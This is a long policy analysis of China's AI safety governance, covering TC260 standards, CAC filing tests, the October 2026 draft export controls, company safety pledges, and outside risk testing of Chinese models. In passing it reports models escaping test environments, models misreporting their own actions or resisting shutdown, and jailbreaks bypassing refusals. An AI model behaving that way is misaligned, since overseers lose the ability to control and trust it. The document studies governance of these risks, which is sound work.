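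Industry groups can also start the process. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, said in the state television report on 央广网 that they can bring users and security companies together to write a group standard, which may later become an industry or national standard. They can also pass on incident reports and collect examples of good practice.

In early 2026 TC260 set up an AI safety working group, WG9. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, suggested watching whether and when the group would publish an update to the standards plan. A new plan would show which of the framework's many risks the committee intends to develop tests for.

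China's AI standards have so far mostly covered familiar risks. According to AI Safety in China, the draft plan of January 2025 included frontier risks, but the country's first national standards on AI security, finalized later that year, dealt with current harms, as the earlier drafts had. The 2025 standard that puts "core socialist values" first illustrates what a finished standard requires of developers.

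TC260 published a guide to AI emergencies on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The guide sets out how to classify incidents, grade their severity and respond to them. Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for this kind of emergency response, and the guide puts it in a form that a company could use. According to AI Safety in China, it refers only briefly to frontier risks.

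The committee's 2026 report on agents is 90 pages long and proposes eight new standards. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, it identifies 11 threats across four things an agent does (perceiving, planning, remembering and acting) and gives a countermeasure for each. Most of the threats are everyday operational problems, such as leaked data, tools used without permission, and one failure setting off others. The report also recommends limits on how independently an agent may act and mechanisms for people to intervene. Concordia AI took these recommendations as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

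Version 3.0 of the framework seems to include much of this work. Its categories of agent risk include planning, memory and action, along with identity and permissions. TC260 also gave agents their own appendix, about twice as long as the other two combined. So the framework shapes the priorities for research and standards, and the research then adds detail to the next edition.

Among these documents, catastrophic risks feature most in those that require the least of companies. The framework and the plan for standards include them, the emergency guide mentions them briefly, and the finished standards focus on current harms instead. This pattern supports Lee's view that Chinese developers usually worry more about political content violations, which can endanger their business, than about future capability thresholds.

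China's national standards may leave out deception and loss of control because methods for measuring them are still immature everywhere, whereas people broadly agree on how to check labels or training data. Testers in China have begun trying to measure these risks. AI Safety in China reported that in February 2026 CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark that covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT's published results a year earlier had narrowed to hallucination. If national standards still omit these subjects once the tests exist, immature methods will be a much less believable explanation.

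### What a company's safety policy adds

Several leading AI companies have published frontier safety policies on how they will deal with severe risks from their most capable models. A company usually describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it as they improve, and commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches it. The company may also promise to hold back the model or stop developing it if the safeguards are not ready.

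Google DeepMind builds its policy around "Critical Capability Levels", according to an analysis titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattack, CBRN misuse, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Companies usually define these levels in words, for example by whether a model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. A numerical threshold, such as a test score, would be easier to check, but few policies rely on one.

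The first edition of TC260's framework proposed that developers register AI systems whose computing and reasoning power had reached "a certain threshold", but gave no figure. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 instead grade systems on three factors. Two of them, where people use a system and how many use it, depend on deployment. A model that could help design a pathogen but is still in the laboratory has no users and no place of use, so only the third factor, its level of intelligence, could raise its grade. A frontier policy is meant to catch such a model before anyone releases or steals it.

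Neither Xinhuanet's release notice for version 3.0 nor the state television report mentions capability thresholds or conditions under which a developer must stop. The television report presents grading as a way to match safeguards to risk. TC260 says in its principles that the authorities should act promptly on risks to human survival, but it also calls innovation in AI the first priority. Chinese researchers are familiar with capability thresholds, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework has "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities.

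The framework has no stopping conditions, so it is limited as evidence of Chinese intentions. A developer could follow its general advice to test models, keep people in control and prepare for emergencies, and still keep training a model that had failed every test. The gap could mean that the government is sincere but has not yet worked out where to stop, or that it never intends to stop.

Company policies have their own weakness, because the company decides whether it has met them. The analysis of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the policy still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. TC260's scheme at least provides for third parties and regulators to check the company's work. Sheehan and Singer also expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does with the comparable framework from its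 own standards agency. If TC260 wrote a capability threshold into a standard, Chinese regulators could make companies meet it before launching a model, whereas a company's voluntary policy cannot bind its competitors.

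## What Chinese law requires, and its limits on releasing and exporting models

TC260's framework is voluntary, but the measures on generative AI that the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023 are legally binding. They took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of the first proposal for a Chinese AI law, the government revised its draft of the measures significantly. The draft had required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could have promised. The final text calls for companies to take effective steps to make answers more accurate.

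The measures apply to services a company offers to the public in mainland China. The company must use lawful training data, protect users' personal information, and keep its model from producing content the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If the model produces forbidden content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

These measures do not apply to a company that builds a model without offering it to the public. They therefore do little about laboratory accidents, even though the latest TC260 framework describes models that broke out of their test environments.

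### How a company files a model

A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. In practice this means almost every public chatbot. The process has roughly five steps:

1. The company tests its training data, its model's answers and its safeguards against TC260's standard, or hires an assessor to do so.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, with its user agreement, its instructions to the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
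3. The provincial office checks the documents and puts its own questions to the model. It can send the company back to make corrections.
4. The office passes the application to the CAC in Beijing for a further review.
5. The CAC issues a filing number, which the company must display, and adds the service to a public list.

A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed needs only a simpler local registration. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened an online system that combines filings for generative AI, algorithms and deepfake tools, according to 极客网's *第一线DYXnet AI 安全方案* (2026), an article promoting a security product.

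TC260 first published the tests in February 2024 and turned them into a national standard the next year. In the 2024 version, staff had to read at least 4,000 random samples of the training data, and at least 96% of them had to be acceptable. The company then had to ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

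In a further test, the model could refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions, some of them about China's political system, history and national heroes. Without this limit, developers could most easily pass the other tests by blocking every sensitive subject, but TC260 evidently wanted chatbots that could discuss politics in an approved way.

Of the 31 risks that the questions must cover, eight come under "core socialist values", including subversion and separatism but also terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in specialised fields. Most of the list is not political in a narrow sense, but TC260 gave the political risks more weight by requiring at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and only 20 on each of the others.

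The 31 risks do not include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. In 2024 TC260 advised developers to be careful with models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to watch for models helping users with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. It specified no tests to go with this advice, so a model could pass every required test and still give a novice useful help with a pathogen.

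China could change this without a new law. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the existing rules already cover a model from its training data to its launch as an online service. If regulators began to worry about pathogens, they could add that risk to the list, along with a set of questions about it.

### Labels, companions and agents

Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to label AI-made text, images, audio and video. They must put a label in the file's metadata and, where the content could mislead people, add a visible or audible notice. Social media platforms must check the metadata for the label and tell users when a post is or may be AI-made. These labels help with fraud and false news but do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

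China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contains the law's first clause on AI. In the clause, the state promises to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring. AI Safety in China found that the clause added no new legal requirements. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

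The 2026 rules on AI companions put much more specific duties on companies. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that companies may not offer virtual romantic relationships to anyone under 18 and must remind adults every two hours that they are talking to a machine. Companies must also guard against emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm.

On 6 November 2026, the industry ministry issued a notice about phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. It covers the permissions the agent uses, its communications, data security and how it carries out tasks. According to a second promotional article from 极客网, manufacturers must go through risk assessments and tests before their devices may connect to the network. The notice ranks below the CAC's measures but should have some force, because a phone maker needs the ministry's network licence to sell in China.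 It does not cover agents that companies run on their own servers, where the most capable ones usually are.

### Why there is still no general AI law

The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, and scholars soon began writing their own:

- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first draft in August 2023. A 2025 update added protection for whistleblowers and required ethics reviews in more cases, according to AI Safety in China.
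- A second group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, followed in 2024. Under Article 9 of its draft, which CSET translated, developers would have to assess and explain the risks of their products and set up human supervision.
- Scholars at Nanjing University released the third in April 2026. AI Safety in China describes it as a short "basic law" of general principles, on which agencies would build more detailed rules.

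AI Safety in China covered the expert drafts in October 2026, alongside the talks with the United States. The legislature has adopted none of them.

Zhang's explanation is that the government is still interested but has changed its method. In two newspaper essays that AI Safety in China summarises, Zhang argues that legislative plans are flexible, and that their new wording suggests legislators will update many laws together. For instance, they could deal with assisted driving when they next revise the Road Traffic Safety Law.

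Amending existing statutes can also strengthen the CAC's enforcement powers while leaving it free to write new rules in months. An agency that writes its own measures can create only minor penalties, so the 2023 measures rely on the Cybersecurity Law and the laws on data and personal information for heavier ones. Where no statute covers an offence, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service.

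The drawback is that nobody gains a power that existing laws do not already contain in some form. Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council suspend AI development in an emergency would probably need a statute. Zhang's account is plausible, but Zhang wrote one of the drafts and has reason to say that the project has not been abandoned.

### The dispute over open weights

The filing rules govern services, so they give the CAC little control over a model's weights once someone has downloaded them. Chinese scholars and officials have debated whether the state should step in earlier.

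The argument for releasing models starts with China's shortage of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors in May that China had 5% of America's compute and was two years behind as a result. When a company publishes its model, developers elsewhere can improve it and other companies can run it for their own customers. The second benefit matters because, as Webster notes, Chinese start-ups struggle to serve users and train the next model at the same time. Domestic chipmakers also benefit, since they can adapt their hardware to a model whose weights they can inspect. They need the help because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

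The other large benefit is influence abroad. Downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in 2025, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, is frank about this purpose, writing that countries that adopt the technology will "naturally accept" the standards that come with it.

Downloads are a poor measure of this, however. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) urge policymakers to look instead at how people use the models. A government that holds a copy of Qwen can also keep running it if relations with China worsen, so China gets less leverage from a published model than from one its companies host. Chinese scholars value open weights at home for the same reason. Banks, ministries and the army can run a model offline and train it on classified data without the risk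 that a foreign supplier will cut them off.

State media have also made a safety argument for openness. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a commentary account run by state television, says that although few companies can train a leading model, far more can test one for dangers. If so, releasing models openly allows more companies to check them.

The main argument against release is that nobody can recall published weights or trace where they have gone. The legal scholar Huang Li wants a "negative list" of models that companies may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in software.

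A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing models changes little, because most people lack the hardware to use the largest ones in a way that threatens China, and the United States already has better ones. Zhipu releases open models, so the engineer has an interest in the answer. The argument also covers only threats to China, and not, for example, a criminal group using rented computers to attack a hospital in another country. It will weaken as hardware gets cheaper.

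Webster asks why Chinese officials had not stopped releases such as Kimi K3 by August 2026, though they could easily have done so. He doubts that they fear dissidents using open models, since the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach an audience. Chinese experts told him that American companies, which people in Silicon Valley estimate are about six months ahead, would probably encounter any new danger first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release.

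That plan depends on discovering the danger in time. If an American laboratory takes eight months to discover what its model can do, the Chinese equivalent may already be public. Users can also make an old model more capable by giving it better tools or further training. Webster thinks a serious cyber or biological incident could persuade Beijing to stop releases of the most advanced models, though Beijing might only require stricter filters on training data.

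Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a compromise in May 2026, at a round table held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Companies would only have to file ordinary open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. The most sensitive technology would in principle stay closed. Cheung and Wang call this "tiered governance" and thought in August that Beijing was moving towards it. It was still a scholar's proposal then, though state media had begun to explain it to the public.

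### The export controls of October 2026

China has long kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The July 2025 revision, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI, in Announcement No. 48 (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026).

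The announcement's additions to the catalogue were a draft, open for comment until 15 November, but its duty to register exports applied at once and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. It must name the buyer, destination, intended use and expected price. Deals already under way must also be registered. The ministry's spokesperson said companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

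Under the draft, any one of several conditions would make a large model "restricted", which means that exporting it would require a licence. 荣 lists them from the annex:

- The developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the world's top ten.
- It provides a service after training on what Chinese law calls "important data".

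The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category. It would also ban the export of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, and of AI technology for generating malicious code. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. The draft also restricts agents that can break a job into 20 or more steps with high accuracy, designs for chips made with processes of 14 nanometres or smaller, and methods for linking clusters of more than 10,000 chips.

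Most of the ways in which Chinese companies reach foreign users remain open, as the spokesperson explained:

| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Not an export |
| Puts a light version on users' own devices | Not an export |
| Installs the model locally abroad | An export that needs a licence |
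| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | An export that can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights | An export that qualifies for an automatic licence |

The controls don't cover technology that is already public, so nobody needs a licence to share a model whose weights are online. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) mentions only this exemption. According to the spokesperson's longer answer, a developer does need a licence to release a new model, but the ministry promises to grant it more or less on request.

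荣 applies the draft rules to particular models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is in the world's top ten. The open versions are exempt from the controls because their weights are public. The draft is stricter on closed models in this respect, so Baidu would need permission to give ERNIE 5.0 to a foreign company.

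This makes sense if the aim is to stop foreigners from acquiring technology that China would otherwise keep to itself, but much less sense as protection against misuse. The spokesperson did cite safety, saying the controls would guard against proliferation and keep AI under human control, and the ban on malicious-code technology fits that reason well. But the main thresholds for models depend on how advanced they are, so a small model trained to design toxins might meet none of them. A restricted model also needs no safety test before its developer publishes it.

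The weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were available to download in the same week that the ministry proposed to control AI cyber tools, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Whether the ban would cover such a model may depend on what the ministry counts as malicious-code technology. Almost any strong coding model can help to write malware, and counting them all would leave the exception for open models with little effect, so the ministry presumably has specialised tools in mind.

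The rule on foreign owners is probably a response to the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to be bought by Meta for more than $2 billion. China's economic planning agency blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Under the new rule, the commerce ministry would learn of such a sale before it went through.

### How the draft compares with the reports that preceded it

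In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. According to Cheung and Wang's account of the report, officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. A host of the Trivium China Podcast said the talks might lead to limits on sending training data and model weights abroad. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* stressed that officials had decided nothing and that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the best future models inside China.

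The October draft is close to the mild end of that range. It restricts transfers of weights to particular foreign companies, but it omits the strictest option, a domestic-only rule for the best models, and the proposed national security offence. Like Chen's scheme, it has a free tier, a licensed tier and a forbidden tier. In the licensed tier, however, the ministry offers an automatic licence, whereas Chen wanted a security assessment before a company published a frontier model. AI Safety in China described the controls as "not the end of open weight", which is right for now.

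Companies may have helped bring this about. Two Beijing lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天, a state media account, that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries since the first draft and that the final version reflected many of the companies' concerns. State media would naturally present the process as responsive, but the generous treatment of open models supports what the lawyers said.

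The same account contains the only reported results of the registration rule. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered, published their technology and licensed it abroad. These two cases suggest that the ministry did not intend to delay ordinary releases, but they cannot show how it would treat a model that worried officials. The ministry also decides how automatic the automatic licences are in practice. Because developers must apply before publishing, officials have a chance to object, which they did not formally have before October.

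Figures on the older rules are also incomplete. The CAC had recorded 346 completed filings by the end of March 2025, and that June it announced that a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products. It does not regularly publish how many models it rejects, or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever held back a chatbot for giving dangerous information, such as how to culture a virus, or only for what the chatbot said about the Party.

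## What Chinese AI companies have promised and done

China's required pre-launch tests do not cover catastrophic risks, so most of what companies do about them is voluntary. In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), a set of public promises. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud business, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign.

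### The December 2024 commitments

The companies promised to do six things:

1. Put a named leader and a team in charge of AI safety, set "safety risk baselines", manage risks from development to deployment, and take suitable precautions with open-source models.
2. Have specialists attack each model before its release or update to find weaknesses (known as red-teaming), and check how large models perform in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
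3. Protect training data from tampering, encrypt operational data and control who can see it.
4. Test the security of the hardware and software that AI runs on, and prepare for incidents.
5. Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. Study the risks of newer systems such as agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

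A company could keep all six promises without checking whether its model helps people make a pathogen. Each company also chooses its own baselines and has not promised any specific action if a model fails to meet them.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). MiniMax and 01.AI joined the following February, according to MLex (2025).

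Some of the wording in the Chinese commitments is identical to wording in the Seoul commitments, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concludes that the Chinese drafters borrowed from the Seoul text. They wrote more about data and infrastructure security and left out the thresholds. Singer suggests that such red lines may have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

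The Chinese pledge has state backing. CAICT announced it, and the industry ministry guides the alliance that organised it. Recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so voluntary promises made through the alliance can become law.

In July 2025 the organisers updated the text, asking companies to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that five more companies signed. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls DeepSeek's absence from this second round conspicuous. A reader replied beneath the article that the second round was only a work plan, which no company had signed yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how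 it was carrying out the original promises. Because the accounts conflict over whether any company signed, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that it was backing away from its promises.

### Red lines and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI supplied the missing thresholds in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its "red lines" are outcomes that nobody should accept, such as a model making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. Its "yellow lines" are early signs that a model is getting close to a red line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already proposed yellow lines, so that developers could test most models lightly and save the demanding checks for those that crossed one.

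The second version, from July 2026, sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. To decide whether a model has crossed one, the developer considers what the model can do, who or what might cause harm with it, and where people will use it. The developer then uses this assessment to place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Model the developer controls | Open-weight model |
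|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and require authorisation | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend release until re-evaluation |

The right-hand column comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document that Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. Open models need their own rules because the usual yellow-zone safeguards (identity checks on users, filters on questions and answers, and oversight of where the model runs) depend on the developer hosting the model.

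Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to attack their own model before publishing it. The developer trains a copy to drop its safeguards, measures the most harmful things it can do, and compares the result with what existing tools can do. The threshold for a dangerous ability should be lower for an open model than for a closed one. If a published model is later found to be in the red zone, the developer can only ask hosting platforms and other users for help.

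The companion document does not analyse loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This reasoning seems hasty. The same contributors warn elsewhere in the document that a fix reaches an open model only if its users choose to install it, which would also be true of a fix for a model that had started resisting shutdown.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied the framework itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that the lab tested leading models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, persuasion and uncontrolled AI research, and found none over a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the analysis under the same title in February 2026. No commercial developer in China appears to have bound itself to the framework. Zhipu has come closest by helping to write the companion, but the companion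 gives advice to developers in general and does not commit Zhipu to suspending anything.

### CnAISDA's members and powers

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, convened the session where the organisers updated the companies' promises, but it is poorly equipped to hold companies to them. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Nothing suggests that it can demand information from a company or delay a release.

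In Chinese it is called a "network", which is more accurate than "association". The members include Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. CCID, an industrial research centre under the industry ministry, is also a member, though it has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest CCID may be there to provide support services, or to argue for development against the members who worry about safety.

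CnAISDA's tie to the state is deliberately vague. An official of the NDRC, the economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs it, but it is not a government agency. Its influence depends on its leaders, who include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. If China adopts such thresholds, individual members will probably do the work. The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, chairs a state standards group on AI safety, according to *AI Safety in China*.

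American trade restrictions have already made the network harder to work with. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. They may still talk to the academy, but AI testing is so technical that it is unclear when a conversation would count as a transfer of technology. Elmgren and colleagues expect the listing to discourage contact.

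### Two ways to release a model that can hack

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During those two weeks, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that a Concordia AI researcher called this the first delay that a Chinese lab had publicly justified on safety grounds.

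The two-week delay gives defenders a head start. Zhipu said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But the delay does not make the model less capable, and Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register to use their strongest hacking models, with no end date for the restriction.

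Zhipu had also helped create the danger it was managing. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, said that cyber ability had "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Axios reported that Zhipu had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise doing so. Both accounts could be true if Zhipu was trying to make the model better at finding bugs and it also became better at carrying out attacks.

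Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The weights became public on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

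Filtering suits an open model better than a delay does, because it still works after release. Tse and colleagues rate it among the most durable defences available, since users cannot easily restore an ability that the model never learned. They also warn that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which ability. Moonshot's new model, for example, still scored far above its predecessor's 33% after filtering, probably because hacking and programming require many of the same skills. Still, Moonshot accepted a loss of nearly ten points on a test that its competitors advertise. That is better evidence of concern than signing a pledge, and Moonshot had not signed the December 2024 pledge.

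In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a department for AI data and safety with the same rank as Seed, its model-building division, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The rank suggests that the subject matters to ByteDance's management, but TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that grew out of a data team and that finds, generates, cleans and grades training data. Such a unit could do the kind of filtering that Moonshot did. Nothing in the description suggests that it tests for dangerous abilities or can stop a launch.

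### What developers publish at release

The fifth promise of December 2024 was to tell the public about a model's risks. The model card for GLM-5.3 lists scores on 16 benchmarks. Three of them measure hacking, a dangerous ability, but Zhipu presents those scores as achievements. The card has no results on how often the model refuses harmful requests, whether it helps with biological weapons, or what the security partners found during the two weeks.

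Only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations, according to a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues. A company that publishes no results may still have run tests. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but kept the results to itself.

Outside testers fill part of the gap. In July 2025 CAICT published an assessment of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two of them high risk. Jeffrey Ding had thought that CAICT's testing had narrowed to hallucination, but he corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* after finding these results. CAICT keeps most results from its newer tests anonymous, however, which makes it hard to hold any one company to its promises.

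### Why the safety policies are missing

By December 2025, 12 companies worldwide had published a frontier safety policy. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by then had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. The 12 companies with policies therefore appear to be the remaining signatories, none of which is Chinese.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that three of the leading developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, still had no published framework as of June 2026. Alibaba and Zhipu received overall grades of D-minus, and DeepSeek received an F. The seven graders included Yi Zeng, one of CnAISDA's leaders, so this was not purely a foreign judgment. France's Mistral also lacked a framework and came last.

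One common explanation is that Chinese companies are short of compute and staff. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A company without enough compute to serve its customers has good reason to run fewer tests. Zhipu may also be short of policy staff, since five of the eight people credited with its open-weight framework are Concordia AI employees.

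A shortage of resources might explain limited testing, but it wouldn't explain the lack of a safety policy, because writing one takes almost no compute. Alibaba and Tencent are also far too large for a lack of staff to be the reason. And Zhipu had enough compute to run GLM-5.3 through all 1,507 tasks of a single hacking benchmark, with no time limit on any of them.

Weak legal pressure explains more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Chinese companies face no such deadline, and the institute's reviewers criticised them for leaving extreme risks entirely to the government. Where Chinese law does set requirements, such as on political content, the same companies run thousands of test questions. But legal pressure doesn't explain everything, since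 Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, before any law required one, and Mistral has not yet published a framework despite European regulation.

Different priorities probably explain much of the rest. Anthropic and several other Western developers wrote their policies because people inside the companies thought their own models might become dangerous. There is less sign of this concern in China. Alvin Graylin reported from Shanghai in July that Chinese companies gave loss of control almost no priority. Hacking, by contrast, can already hurt a company's own customers, which may be why both Zhipu and Moonshot acted on it first.

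The Western policies have also weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also diluted or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Chinese companies are still well behind in what they publish, but less so in what they have firmly promised to do if a model proves dangerous, because few companies anywhere now promise to stop while their competitors continue.

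## What safety tests of Chinese models have found

Most public evidence about the safety of Chinese models comes from outside testers, including Concordia AI, the American and British governments, and the state-affiliated Chinese academy CAICT. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found a published safety result for only 31 of them, and for only nine by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

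### Concordia AI's risk monitor

In late 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which runs the same benchmarks on models from 15 developers in China and abroad. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

Each model gets two scores in each of these areas. The capability score measures dangerous knowledge and skill, such as the ability to work out why a laboratory procedure failed. The safety score measures restraint, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass its refusals). For loss of control, the testers also look at honesty, because a model that misreports its own actions is harder to supervise.

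The risk index rises with a model's capability score and falls with its safety score. If two models answer questions about pathogens equally well, the one that refuses fewer harmful questions has the higher index. The index can also rise when safeguards stay the same, because models have become better at biology.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports a similar pattern in the platform's first results. Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index on record rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

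Results varied among companies from the same country. The index stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. In the three misuse areas, the index for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell. The index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Grok, from the American company xAI, had the sharpest increase in loss-of-control risk.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss-of-control risks had stagnated. One plausible reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, while training it to be honest or accept a shutdown is harder, as is checking that the training worked.

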